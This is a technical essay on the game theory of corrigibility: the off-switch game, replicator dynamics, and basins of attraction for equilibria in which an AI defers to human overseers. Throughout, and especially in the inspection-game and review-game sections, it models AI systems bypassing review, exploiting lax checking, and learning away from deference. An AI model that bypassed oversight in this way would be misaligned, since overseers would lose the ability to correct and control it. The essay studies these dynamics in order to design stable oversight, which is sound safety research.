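# Stability and Basins of Attraction of Corrigible Equilibria under Learning Dynamics

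## Deference as an equilibrium, and what makes an equilibrium an attractor

A corrigible AI system accepts human correction, modification or shutdown and does not undermine it. Nate Soares and colleagues set out the requirements in 2015, and Nayebi (2025) restates them in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*. The system must shut down when asked, not stop people from pressing the shutdown button, not seek to press the button itself, build only successors that also respect shutdown, and otherwise pursue its normal goal. Nayebi also proves that being corrigible and being beneficial are logically independent. A system can respond faithfully to human control and still do harm on average, for instance when the people in control judge badly.

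Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can be used to study an AI and its overseers together. In several models, an AI that submits to correction and a human who corrects competently form a *deference equilibrium*, meaning that neither gains by being the only one to change. That result applies to parties who already behave this way. But developers retrain AI systems, and overseers learn, tire and leave, so it also matters whether parties who keep adapting to each other would reach the equilibrium, stay near it, and return to it after a disturbance. Few published works address this question directly, and much of the relevant evidence comes from related models of learning, cooperation and delegation.

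### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the simplest model of deference. An AI can take an action whose value to the human is u. The human knows u, while the AI has only a probability distribution over it. The AI moves first. It can bypass oversight and act at once, which yields u. It can switch itself off, which yields 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to allow it, which yields u, or stop it, which yields 0. Both players receive the same payoff, because the AI's goal is to maximise the human's utility.

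Suppose the human is rational and stops the action exactly when u is negative. Waiting then yields u in the good cases and 0 in the bad ones, an average of E[max(u, 0)], where E stands for the expected value. Without the human, the AI can only compare the average value of the action with zero and take the better, which yields max(E[u], 0). The gain from waiting is the difference:

gain = E[max(u, 0)] − max(E[u], 0)

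Any number u equals max(u, 0) − max(−u, 0), so E[u] = E[max(u, 0)] − E[max(−u, 0)]. When E[u] is positive, the AI's alternative to waiting is to act, and subtracting E[u] leaves

gain = E[max(−u, 0)]

This is the expected loss that competent review prevents, or the *value of correction*, L. (When E[u] is negative the AI would otherwise switch itself off, and the gain is E[max(u, 0)], the value of the good actions that the human rescues.)

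Suppose u is +2 with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.4 on average, and waiting is worth 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. The gain from waiting is 0.8, which equals the expected harm avoided, 0.4 × 2.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative when the human is rational, and that it is strictly positive when the AI also assigns some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The proof depends on the human's choice carrying information about u. If the human pressed the switch at random, waiting would yield a weighted average of E[u] and 0, which cannot exceed the larger of the two. They illustrate the problem with a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

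Suppose, using the numbers above, that the human makes the wrong call with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 1.2 − 2e, and the AI does better to wait only when e is below 0.4. More generally, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) covers arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, and finds that the AI's best choice depends on five statistics.

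Deference can also stop being optimal when the AI has information that the human lacks. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting files. Only the human knows which of two operating systems is running, and only the assistant knows which of the two the code suits. If the assistant always waits for the human's decision, the average payoff is 1. The average rises to 7/4 if the assistant waits only with code for the newer system, which can crash the computer, and runs code for the older system without asking, since at worst it fails harmlessly. The best joint policy therefore has the assistant sometimes bypass the human, even though the human is perfectly rational. In some of these games, giving the human more information makes the AI defer less in optimal play.

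### Nash equilibrium, strict equilibrium and ties

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing strategy alone. A player may still have other strategies that do equally well. In a *strict equilibrium*, any player who changes strategy alone does worse.

In the numerical case, an AI that waits and a human who stops exactly the harmful actions each receive 1.2. If the AI acts immediately, it gets 0.4, and if the human allows every action, the human also gets 0.4. Every other deviation also lowers the deviating player's payoff, so this deference equilibrium is strict.

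The same game has a worse equilibrium. Suppose the AI always acts at once, and the human, if consulted, would press the switch at random. The AI would get only 0.2 from waiting, compared with 0.4 from acting, so it has no reason to wait. Pressing at random doesn't lower the human's payoff, because the AI never asks. Neither can gain by changing strategy alone, and both get a third of what they could have had.

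Multi-agent influence diagrams represent games of this kind as graphs of chance events, decisions and payoffs, and analysts can compute equilibria from them. They contain no rule for how the players reach one equilibrium rather than another.

### From equilibrium to attractor

The *state space* is the set of all situations the parties could be in, and the *learning dynamics* are the rule each party follows when changing its behaviour in response to results.

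Each state of the system can be drawn as a point in a square. The horizontal position, x, is the probability that the AI waits for the human instead of acting at once. The vertical position, y, is the share of overseers who review competently; the rest press the switch at random. The deference equilibrium is the top right corner, where the AI always waits and every overseer is competent. The learning dynamics attach an arrow to every point, and following the arrows from a starting point shows how the state changes over time.

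A point where the arrow has zero length is a rest point. *Penalty-regulated dynamics and robust learning procedures in games* (2013) gives the standard definitions of stability. A rest point is *Lyapunov stable* if the state stays arbitrarily close to it whenever it starts close enough. It is *attracting* if every start in some neighbourhood eventually leads to it. It is *asymptotically stable* if it is both, so that small disturbances stay small and then die out. Both properties matter for oversight, because a system that always returned to deference, but only after a long period of unsupervised action, would be attracting and still dangerous.

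An *attractor* is a state, or a set of states, to which the system returns from every nearby starting point. Its *basin of attraction* is the set of all starting points that lead to it. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (2012) also defines a local basin, which contains a ball around the rest point only if paths that start in the ball stay inside it as they converge. The boundary between two basins is a *separatrix*. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (2026) gives an example in a model of people handing work to AI. The model has two attracting states, one high-skill and one low-skill, with a saddle between them. A saddle is a rest point that attracts paths along one curve and repels them to either side of it. That curve is the separatrix, and two people who start close together on opposite sides of it end up far apart.

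For the arrows themselves, the usual choice is the *replicator dynamics*, under which a strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. An AI and its overseers have different strategies and occupy different roles, so they need the two-population version. Tuyls, Pérolat and colleagues (2018), in *Symmetric Decomposition of Asymmetric Games*, write it as

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ [(Ay)ᵢ − xᵀAy]

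dyⱼ/dt = yⱼ [(xᵀB)ⱼ − xᵀBy]

Here xᵢ is the share of the first population using strategy i, yⱼ the share of the second using strategy j, and A and B are the two payoff tables. (Ay)ᵢ is what strategy i earns against the current mix of opponents, and xᵀAy is the first population's average payoff. The equations are coupled because any change in y alters the payoffs that drive x, and vice versa.

Applied to the square, with the off-switch payoffs used so far, they become very short. Waiting earns the AI 0.2 + y and acting earns it 0.4. Competence earns the overseers 1 more than carelessness, but only in the fraction x of cases where the AI consults them. Hence

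dx/dt = x(1 − x)(y − 0.2)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)x

Nobody has fitted this illustrative game to data, but it shows how the definitions apply. The deference corner is asymptotically stable. On the left edge, where the AI never waits, the state does not change because the overseers are never consulted and get no feedback. The points on that edge below y = 0.2 are Lyapunov stable but not asymptotically stable. If the AI briefly experiments with waiting, it returns to never waiting, but the overseers improve slightly in the meantime and keep that improvement.

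A separatrix runs from the left edge at y = 0.2 down to the bottom right corner, and starting points below it lead to permanent bypass. When 5 per cent of overseers are competent, the separatrix is at about x = 0.13. At that level, an AI that starts by waiting 10 per cent of the time eventually stops waiting altogether, while one that starts at 20 per cent ends up always waiting, with competent overseers. The payoffs, players and learning rule are the same in both cases.

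### What the equations idealise

The mathematics of population dynamics carries over to a trained model better than its biological vocabulary suggests. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that a strategy's population share and a policy's probability of choosing an action are the same number. Some simple learning rules also converge to the replicator equations over any fixed stretch of time as the update size shrinks to zero. In one such rule, cross-learning, an agent raises the probability of the action it just took in proportion to the reward.

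A language model can also behave roughly like a population. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to answer about half the time as "Alice", who solved questions carrying label A and refused those carrying label B, and otherwise as "Bob", who did the opposite. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on label A alone. The probability of answering as Alice rose to 1. Accuracy rose from 40 to 63 per cent on label A and fell from 40 per cent to zero on label B, although the underlying questions were the same. The training changed the mixture of policies but apparently did not change the policies themselves much. However, this model was built to be a mixture, and an ordinary model may not divide so neatly into separate policies.

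Ordinary training also follows a distorted version of the replicator equations. Barzdukas and colleagues show that the exact replicator form requires the natural gradient, a variant of gradient ascent that corrects for how the parameters map onto probabilities. *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026) likewise treats the replicator equation as a simplification chosen because it is tractable. For two strategies, one can calculate that standard gradient ascent multiplies the replicator speed by 2x(1 − x), where x is the probability that the model waits. That factor is 0.5 when the model waits half the time and about 0.02 when it waits one time in a hundred, so a rare behaviour recovers much more slowly than the replicator equation predicts. The distortion leaves the rest points in place but moves the separatrix, because the separatrix's position depends on how fast each party learns relative to the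 other.

Exploration adds another term to the dynamics. Garrido-Merchán explains that if a model keeps sampling its options with some fixed randomness, the dynamics settle at a point where every option retains some probability, so the best available outcome is a model that nearly always defers. Replicator dynamics only reweight strategies that are already present, so a strategy with a share of zero stays at zero. Real training, however, can produce behaviours that nobody listed at the start.

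Replicator dynamics are harder to justify for the overseers than for the model. The derivations concern learning algorithms, whereas human reviewers learn from a few noisy cases, follow instructions, and do not adjust to mistakes they never hear about. Changes in the reviewers' behavior also change the conditions under which the model learns. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and Omidshafiei, 2019) found that standard policy-gradient training can do badly when conditions shift even mildly, and that a one-line change bringing the update closer to the replicator form helps it adapt quickly. Results about replicator dynamics are best read as showing the direction of the incentives, while the speed of learning and the exact basin boundaries remain uncertain.

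### Why an equilibrium may not be enough

The claim at issue is that a deference equilibrium provides safety only if it is an attractor. Otherwise, a lapse by either side can persist or grow, and the proof that deference is optimal at the equilibrium does not apply away from it.

Existing definitions of corrigibility mostly don't require the equilibrium to be an attractor. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) extend the off-switch game to two AI agents that can each act or ask a human, who plays a fixed strategy. They call the game corrigible when it has a single Nash equilibrium, in which both agents ask. They leave learning dynamics to further work, but worry that trained agents might "learn their way" out of the corrigible region.

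Players may not reach an equilibrium even when it is the only one. Rock-paper-scissors has one equilibrium, in which each player mixes the three moves equally, but under replicator dynamics the players circle it forever. Garrido-Merchán points out that their average reward stays at zero throughout, so a developer watching the reward curve would think training had converged. Sato, in *Coupled Replicator Equations for the Dynamics of Learning in Multiagent Systems*, derives such equations from reinforcement learners and reports that the possible outcomes include stable cycles and chaos. If an equilibrium in which both agents ask with certainty is strict, it attracts nearby strategies under these dynamics, but strictness alone does not establish how far the attraction extends.

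Dable-Heath and colleagues also hypothesise that agents which keep updating on what the human does will converge on the human's true preferences and then lose corrigibility, because an agent that is sure of the answer gains little from an imperfect supervisor. A calculation from the off-switch game supports this. If the action is worth +2 with probability p and −2 otherwise, and p is above one half, the AI does better to wait for the human only while the human's error rate is below 1 − p. A reviewer who errs 10 per cent of the time is therefore worth consulting at p = 0.6, but not once the AI has learned enough to put p at 0.95. Learning changes the payoffs, so deference can stop being an equilibrium even for players who had already reached it. Dable-Heath and colleagues suggest limiting how far agents can move from their initial configuration, which would preserve deference but give up some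 of the benefit of learning.

### Three things called a basin

Discussions of corrigibility use "basin" in three senses, and readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about another. In the game-theoretic sense used so far, a point is a pattern of behaviour by an AI and its overseers, and it moves as they adapt to each other.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has argued that a nearly corrigible AI would tend to become more corrigible. In this argument, each point in the state space is an AI design, or the preferences it embodies, and movement between points comes from the AI helping its developers find and repair its defects or build better successors. No replicator equation describes this process, and the argument's supporters and critics disagree about whether it happens at all.

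Researchers who study fine-tuning use the word "basin" for regions of a model's weights, the numerical parameters that training adjusts. A model may keep its safe behaviour under every small change to its weights, but often nothing moves the weights back afterwards. *Tolerance region* is the more accurate name unless someone has shown a restoring force. The difference matters when the changes aren't random. A model can tolerate noise in any direction and still lose its deference under retraining, if careless overseers keep rewarding answers that bypass them and each update moves the weights a little further in the same direction.

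## Which deference equilibria learning can hold in place

In the off-switch example, the corner where the AI always waits and every overseer reviews competently attracts nearby behaviour because it is a strict equilibrium. Many plausible models of oversight lack a strict deference equilibrium, and learning behaves quite differently in them. If checking takes effort, overseers do better to stop checking an AI that always complies. If harmful proposals are very rare, careful and careless reviewers get almost the same payoff.

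### Evolutionary stability between distinct roles

Biologists met a similar problem in the 1970s when they studied animal contests. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, define an *evolutionarily stable strategy* as one that no mutant can outperform once the whole population uses it. Cressman and Apaloo (2016), in *Evolutionary Game Theory*, give the standard formal version. Write π(a, b) for the payoff to strategy a against strategy b. Then s is evolutionarily stable if, for every alternative m,

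π(m, s) ≤ π(s, s)

and, whenever these two are equal,

π(m, m) < π(s, m)

The first condition makes s a best reply to itself. The second deals with ties, where a mutant does as well against s as s does against itself. Such a mutant could spread by chance, so s has to do better than the mutant in the rarer contests against mutants.

Mixed strategies can pass this test when the contestants are interchangeable, and Maynard Smith and Parker conclude that the stable strategy in symmetric contests is likely to be mixed. When the contestants have distinct roles, the tie-breaking condition can never hold. Reinhard Selten (1978; journal version 1980) proved that only strict equilibria are evolutionarily stable in such games, in *A note on evolutionarily stable strategies in asymmetric animal conflicts*.

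Geritz (2011) presents a version of the proof in lecture notes. Suppose the resident strategy is "as the AI, play x; as the overseer, play y", and another overseer strategy, y′, earns exactly as much against x. A mutant that plays x as the AI and y′ as the overseer ties with the residents, so the second condition applies. The mutant differs from the residents only as the overseer, and in that role it always faces an AI playing x, whether that AI is a resident or a mutant. The two therefore tie again, but the condition requires the resident to do strictly better. So a tie in either role disqualifies the strategy. Mixed strategies always involve a tie, because a player randomises only between options that earn the same.

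Geritz adds that the kind and degree of asymmetry don't matter as long as both players recognise it, which an AI and a human reviewer presumably do. The result requires each player's payoff to depend only on the other role. If reviewing were worth less to an overseer when many colleagues were also reviewing, a mixed state could be stable.

### Why a strict equilibrium attracts

The replicator dynamics lead to the same conclusion by a calculation. With two strategies on each side they take the form

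dx/dt = x(1 − x) f(y)

dy/dt = y(1 − y) g(x)

where f(y) is what the AI gains by deferring instead of bypassing, and g(x) is what an overseer gains by reviewing competently. The *Jacobian* is the table of derivatives that shows how each rate of change responds to a small change in each variable:

| | effect of a change in x | effect of a change in y |
|---|---|---|
| on dx/dt | (1 − 2x) f(y) | x(1 − x) f′(y) |
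| on dy/dt | y(1 − y) g′(x) | (1 − 2y) g(x) |

The Jacobian's eigenvalues are the rates at which small disturbances grow (if positive) or shrink (if negative). At the deference corner, where x = y = 1, the two cross-effects vanish and the eigenvalues are −f(1) and −g(1). Both are negative exactly when f(1) and g(1) are positive, that is, when the equilibrium is strict.

In the off-switch example the eigenvalues are −0.8 and −1. The AI's loss from deviating, 0.8, is the value of correction, L, which is the harm that competent review prevents. The AI's lapses therefore die out at rate L, and more slowly when review prevents less harm.

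At an equilibrium inside the square, both parties are indifferent, so f(y) and g(x) are zero and the diagonal entries of the table are zero instead. The eigenvalues are then plus and minus the square root of the product of the cross-effects. If that product is positive, one eigenvalue is positive and the point is a saddle. If it is negative, both eigenvalues are imaginary, so small disturbances rotate around the point and, to a first approximation, neither grow nor shrink. The eigenvalues do not both have a negative real part in either case.

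### An inspection game that never settles

An illustrative inspection game shows what the rotation looks like. Unlike the AI in the off-switch game, this one has goals of its own. It earns 0 by complying, gains 1 by bypassing review unnoticed, and loses 3 if the overseer checks. An unchecked bypass costs the overseer 4. A check costs the overseer 1 and stops any bypass before it does harm. Let x be the AI's compliance rate and y the overseer's checking rate. Complying beats bypassing by 4y − 1, and checking beats not checking by 3 − 4x, so

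dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 1)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(3 − 4x)

No corner is an equilibrium. If the AI always complies, the overseer stops checking. The AI then does better by bypassing, which makes checking worthwhile again. The only equilibrium is x = 3/4, y = 1/4, where the cross-effects are +0.75 and −0.75 and the eigenvalues are therefore ±0.75i.

Imaginary eigenvalues do not settle what happens further from the equilibrium, but this game has a conserved quantity that does:

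H = 3 ln x + ln(1 − x) + ln y + 3 ln(1 − y)

Differentiating H along the dynamics gives (3 − 4x)(4y − 1) + (1 − 4y)(3 − 4x), which is zero. H is therefore constant along each trajectory, and each trajectory follows a closed loop around the equilibrium. The equilibrium is Lyapunov stable, but nearby trajectories don't converge to it, and a disturbance moves the parties to a different loop.

If the AI starts at 98 per cent compliance and the overseer starts by checking a quarter of the time, checking falls to 2 per cent because there is almost nothing to catch. Compliance then drops as low as 30 per cent before checking recovers. In numerical integration, compliance is above 90 per cent for a little under half of each cycle and below 50 per cent for over a fifth of it. When compliance drops below 50 per cent, the overseer is checking fewer than 4 per cent of cases.

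Compliance averages exactly 75 per cent over each full cycle, so an auditor who looked only at the average couldn't distinguish this history from steady behaviour at the equilibrium. The average rate of unchecked bypasses is also the same as at the equilibrium, 3/16. But the cycle bunches the bypasses together, which is worse if harms compound or if one bypass makes the next easier. Simulated users who adjust how closely they check an AI go through similar cycles.

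### What is proved about regularised learning

The replicator equation belongs to a large family of learning rules called *follow the regularised leader*. Each player keeps a running total of what every option has earned or would have earned, then picks the mix of options that maximises this total minus a penalty for relying too heavily on any one option. An entropy penalty produces the replicator dynamics, and a quadratic penalty produces a form of gradient ascent.

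Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, prove that only strict Nash equilibria can be asymptotically stable under any rule in this family, for any finite number of players and options. Earlier work had shown the converse, that strict equilibria are asymptotically stable. The proof uses the fact that the dynamics preserve the volume of any region of possible running totals. An equilibrium in which every option is in use would have to shrink that volume towards zero to attract its whole neighbourhood, so it cannot do so. The argument does not apply to pure equilibria, because there the totals can go to infinity while the behaviour converges.

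The theorem assumes an idealised setting in which time is continuous, every player sees what each option would have earned, and the equilibria are *quasi-strict*, meaning that any option that earns as much as those in use is itself in use. Almost all payoff tables satisfy the last condition, but some models of oversight do not.

Flokas and colleagues also prove that every asymptotically stable set contains a pure strategy profile when the penalty becomes infinitely steep at the edges of the strategy space, as the entropy penalty does. The inspection game's loops contain no pure profile, so none of them can attract nearby play. Flokas and colleagues also cite a proof that discrete versions of these rules move away from a mixed equilibrium in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The inspection game is zero-sum once we remove the part of each player's payoff that the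 player cannot influence, so under discrete updates the swings in compliance would widen over time.

Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, remove the first two idealisations. Their players update in discrete rounds from noisy estimates, and may see only the reward for the action they took, which is closer to how reinforcement learning trains a model. The equivalence still holds, but probabilistically. For any probability below 1, play that starts close enough to a strict equilibrium stays close and converges to it with at least that probability. No mixed equilibrium has this property. Convergence is not certain because a single very unlucky estimate can move the players too far from the equilibrium, possibly for good.

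The positive result requires the systematic error in the reward estimates to go to zero and the random error to stay under control as the learning rate shrinks. The negative result requires only enough noise that two options used at the equilibrium sometimes appear to have different payoffs. The condition on systematic error matters for oversight because reviewers may consistently over-reward confident answers that bypass them. If they do, the AI learns a different game from the intended one, and deference is still a strict equilibrium of that game only if the bias is smaller than the AI's true loss from deviating, which is 0.8 in the off-switch example.

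Given these theorems, the payoffs are the first thing to examine when deference won't hold. No rule in the family makes the inspection game's mixed equilibrium attracting, but changing the game can create a strict equilibrium. If the overseer's employer paid 1.5 for each check, checking would beat not checking by 4.5 − 4x, which is positive even when the AI always complies. Full compliance with full checking would then be a strict equilibrium with eigenvalues −3 and −0.5, though the employer would have to keep paying for checks that find nothing.

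### Sets closed under better replies

Learning can also settle into a region without settling on a point. *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games* (Boone and Mertikopoulos, 2023) characterises the regions where learning stays as those that are *closed under better replies*. Each region contains every mix of a chosen subset of each player's options. It is closed under better replies if, from any point in it, every strategy that would do at least as well for a player is also in the region, so a player who leaves always does worse.

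They prove that such a set is stable and attracting, again with arbitrarily high probability, if and only if it is closed under better replies. The proof assumes a steep penalty, bias in the payoff estimates that shrinks to zero, and noise that grows at most slowly. It covers players who see only their own rewards. With an entropy penalty, the distance to the set shrinks exponentially in the sum of the learning rates so far. The result extends Ritzberger and Weibull's theorem for the replicator dynamics, and it reduces to the theorem about strict equilibria when the set is a single point.

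The result does not limit where learning can go in the inspection game. The only set closed under better replies is the whole square of mixed strategies, because in any smaller set some player can gain by switching to a strategy outside it.

Some other games have more useful stable sets. In the off-switch example, waiting earns the AI 0.2 + y and acting earns 0.4. If developers add a reward of more than 0.2 for submitting proposals, waiting is better even when every overseer is careless. The set in which the AI always waits, with any mixture of overseers, is then closed under better replies, and learning returns to it after a small disturbance. This guarantees that the AI submits to review but not that the review is any good, and a stable set protects people only if its worst point is acceptable.

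*Strictness and Evolutionary Stability* (Balkenborg, 1994) extends the idea of a strict equilibrium from a single point to a set of equilibria. In games between distinct roles, the evolutionarily stable sets correspond to these strict sets.

Both approaches describe where play goes from day to day, which is a stronger claim than the better-known guarantees about averages. A learner has "no regret" if its long-run average payoff is at least as good as that of the best single option in hindsight. This can guarantee very little. In an example from Boone and Mertikopoulos, two players in a four-option game coordinate on two options, each strictly worse than another available option whatever the opponent does. Their regret is still negative throughout, so they would pass a regret audit.

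### Mixed equilibria that smoothed learning can reach

Some learning rules outside this family approach mixed equilibria. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (So and Ma, 2025) studies players who each round move only a fraction η of the way towards a *smoothed best response* to the opponent's current behaviour. Playing a smoothed best response means mostly picking the better option, with some randomness controlled by a parameter β.

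Their test uses a different Jacobian, J, which describes how each player's incentive to change strategy depends on the others' strategies. An equilibrium is *uniformly stable* if the eigenvalues of H⁻¹J are purely imaginary for every positive-definite matrix H that treats the players separately. (This H is unrelated to the conserved quantity above.) Roughly, the players must circle the equilibrium without spiralling outwards, however fast each learns relative to the others. So and Ma prove that if a game's only equilibrium is mixed and the condition holds throughout a neighbourhood of it, smoothed learning converges locally to a nearby point for every β, provided η is small enough. That point approaches the true equilibrium as β goes to zero. If the condition fails at the equilibrium itself, some smoothing rules become unstable once β is small.

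The inspection game passes. Its incentives are 4y − 1 and 3 − 4x, so at every point of the square J has zeros on the diagonal and 4 and −4 off it. The eigenvalues are ±4i/√(h₁h₂), which are imaginary for any positive h₁ and h₂. Convergence here doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because the learning rule is different and the players converge to a smoothed equilibrium close to the Nash equilibrium.

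With entropy smoothing and β = 1, one can calculate that the parties settle at about 74 per cent compliance and 51 per cent checking, and that they converge locally for any η between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, they settle at about 77 per cent compliance and 28 per cent checking, but only if η is below roughly 0.035. Parties who respond more sharply to incentives therefore have to adjust more slowly, or the cycling returns.

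Even when learning succeeds, the AI bypasses review about a quarter of the time. Smoothing removes the cycle but not the incentive to bypass review.

So and Ma also prove that locally uniformly stable equilibria are collectively rational in the sense that no nearby joint change would make every player better off. This guarantee excludes the part of each player's payoff that only others can affect, which in oversight includes the harm an AI does to people. In the inspection game, the equilibrium gives the AI 0 and the overseer −1. If the AI complied 90 per cent of the time and the overseer never checked, the AI would get 0.1 and the overseer −0.4. Both would be better off, but neither would have a reason to keep behaving this way.

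### Drift when every proposal is harmless

The theorems of Flokas and colleagues do not cover equilibria in which an unused option ties with the one in use. Such ties are common in oversight because two strategies earn the same whenever they differ only in situations that never arise. For example, a reviewer who would stop any harmful proposal and one who approves everything get identical results as long as every proposal is harmless.

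A variant of the off-switch game shows how the pull towards deference fades. Let an action be worth −2 with probability h, where h is below one half, and +2 otherwise, and let careless overseers approve everything instead of pressing the switch at random. Waiting then earns the AI 2hy more than acting, and competence earns the overseers 2hx more than rubber-stamping:

dx/dt = x(1 − x) · 2hy

dy/dt = y(1 − y) · 2hx

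Both eigenvalues at the deference corner are −2h, and L is 2h. When h is 0.4, lapses die out at a rate of 0.8. When h is 0.01, the rate is 0.02, so recovery takes forty times as long. When h is zero, every point in the square is a rest point, and nothing selects for competent correction or for an AI that waits. Training that improves the AI's proposals lowers h, so making the AI's actions safer also weakens the feedback that keeps its oversight working.

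Once selection is this weak, other influences determine how behaviour changes. *Drift* is movement among equally rewarded strategies, caused by turnover, mistakes or habits carried over from other work. Suppose drift adds a term δ(½ − y) to the overseers' equation, as if a small fraction δ of them kept adopting one of the two strategies at random. With δ at 0.02 and an AI that always waits, the share of competent overseers settles at 99 per cent when h is 0.4, at 71 per cent when h is 0.01, and at 50 per cent when h is zero. It settles lower if new habits favour approval or unused skill decays. While h is zero, the decline does not affect outcomes, so no record of outcomes shows it. If harmful proposals return when the share is 50 per cent, half of them get through.

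*Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) gives the classic analysis of drift, using the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a split of a sum of money, and both players get nothing if the responder refuses. Standard theory predicts that responders accept any positive offer and that proposers therefore offer almost nothing. In experiments, proposers most often offer half.

Their simplified version has two offers. A high offer gives each side 2. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and both get nothing if the responder refuses. When every proposer makes the high offer, responders who would refuse a low one earn exactly as much as those who would accept it. High offers remain the best choice as long as at least a third of responders would refuse a low one. The equilibria therefore form a line, and selection does not favour any point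 on it over another.

Gale and colleagues then add noise to both populations. Noisy proposers occasionally make low offers, which reduce the payoff of responders who refuse them. Noise among responders pushes them towards an even split between refusing and accepting low offers. In the limit of small noise, the outcome depends on the ratio between the two noise levels. If the responders' noise is more than 3 + 2√2 (about 5.8) times the proposers', a stable state survives in which nearly all offers are high and between 41 and 50 per cent of responders would refuse a low one. Below that ratio, only the equilibrium with low offers survives. Gale and colleagues argue that the result holds for most learning rules under which a strategy's growth rate rises smoothly with its payoff advantage, but not for rules under which everyone switches at once to whichever strategy is even slightly better.

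A responder's readiness to refuse and a reviewer's readiness to stop a harmful action can both go unexercised for a long time, but occasional tests affect them in opposite ways. Low offers weaken the responder's readiness because refusing them means giving up money, whereas harmful proposals strengthen the reviewer's competence because stopping them benefits the reviewer. Planted test proposals could therefore maintain selection for this competence when real proposals are harmless, as long as reviewers are rewarded for catching the planted ones.

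Gale and colleagues also let the noise depend on what is at stake, assuming that people pay less attention to choices that matter less. In a full version of the game with 40 units to divide, responders became noisier than proposers, and proposers ended up offering 9 units under all 16 combinations of settings that they report. By the same reasoning, reviewers' behaviour should be noisiest when they never see a harmful proposal, because they then have little at stake in each case. *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* cautions that a two-offer model is a reliable guide only when its place in the full game is worked out explicitly, and the same is true of models with two kinds of reviewer.

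Drift can also be slow enough to look like equilibrium. In one simulation by Gale and colleagues, with the proposers' noise at 0.01 and the responders' at 0.0001, the most common offer was 9 when the proposers' behaviour had stopped changing to five decimal places. By the time nothing changed to fifteen decimal places, the most common offer had fallen to 1.

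## How large the safe basin is and how to measure it

A strict deference equilibrium attracts nearby behaviour, but the theorems that show this do not establish how close the parties must start. A developer who pairs a new model with untested reviewers needs to know whether they start inside the basin and how large a later lapse the arrangement can recover from. The off-switch example is too favourable a test because it has no payoff penalty for waiting or careful reviewing.

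### A game in which deferring and reviewing both have a cost

The following *review game* is an illustration, not a published model. An AI either defers, by submitting its action for review, or bypasses the human. The human either reviews properly or rubber-stamps. Deferring costs d, for instance in delay. Staying ready to review costs r, in staff time and training, and the human pays this whether or not the AI defers. When the AI defers and the human reviews, the review prevents an expected loss of L, the value of correction. Both parties receive the same payoff, measured here relative to bypass with rubber-stamping:

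| | human reviews | human rubber-stamps |
|---|---|---|
| AI defers | L − d − r | −d |
| AI bypasses | −r | 0 |

Let x be the share of cases in which the AI defers and y the share in which the human reviews. Deferring earns the AI y(L − d − r) − (1 − y)d, and bypassing earns it −yr. The difference is Ly − d. The same subtraction for the human gives Lx − r, so the replicator equations are

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(Ly − d)

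dy/dt = y(1 − y)(Lx − r)

When the AI always defers and the human always reviews, an AI that deviates alone loses L − d and a human who deviates alone loses L − r. Deference with review is therefore a strict equilibrium only if L exceeds both d and r. Bypass with rubber-stamping is a strict equilibrium whenever d and r are positive, because an AI that switches alone to deferring loses d and a human who switches alone to reviewing loses r. So whenever deference with review is an attractor in this game, bypass with rubber-stamping is one too.

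A rest point lies between the two corners at x = r/L, y = d/L, where both parties are indifferent. Each party's incentive rises with the other's good behaviour, so the cross-effects in the Jacobian are both positive and the point is a saddle. The separatrix runs through it from the top left corner of the square to the bottom right. The shared payoff acts as a potential function that rises along every path, so the game has no cycles, unlike the inspection game.

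The separatrix follows from a conserved quantity, as the loops of the inspection game did:

K = d ln y + (L − d) ln(1 − y) − r ln x − (L − r) ln(1 − x)

K stays constant along every path, so the separatrix consists of points where K has the same value as at the saddle. Multiplying L, d and r by the same number changes only the speed of the motion, so the basin depends on the ratios d/L and r/L.

Suppose d = 0.1 and r = 0.3. With L = 0.8, the saddle lies at x = 3/8, y = 1/8, and numerical integration shows that about 85 per cent of the square leads to deference. With L = 0.4, the saddle moves to x = 3/4, y = 1/4, and the separatrix becomes the diagonal x + y = 1, so exactly half the square leads to deference. On that diagonal, dx/dt + dy/dt = x(1 − x)(L − d − r), which is zero when L = d + r, so a path that starts on the diagonal stays on it.

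If each proposal is worth −2 with probability h and +2 otherwise, as in the earlier example of drift, then L = 2h. Rarer harmful proposals mean a lower L and a smaller basin:

| Harmful share, h | L | Saddle (x, y) | Share of the square leading to deference | Rate at which reviewers' lapses die out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.38, 0.13 | 85% | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50, 0.17 | 75% | 0.30 |
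| 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.75, 0.25 | 50% | 0.10 |
| 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.94, 0.31 | 28% | 0.02 |

Below h = 0.15, L is smaller than r and deference is no longer an equilibrium.

If L counts all the harm, the basin shrinks for a good reason. When L is below d + r, the burden of deference with review outweighs its benefit, and both parties do better without it. But if the training reward and the reviewers' pay leave out harm to outsiders, learning responds to an L that is too low, and the true value of correction may still be well above d + r.

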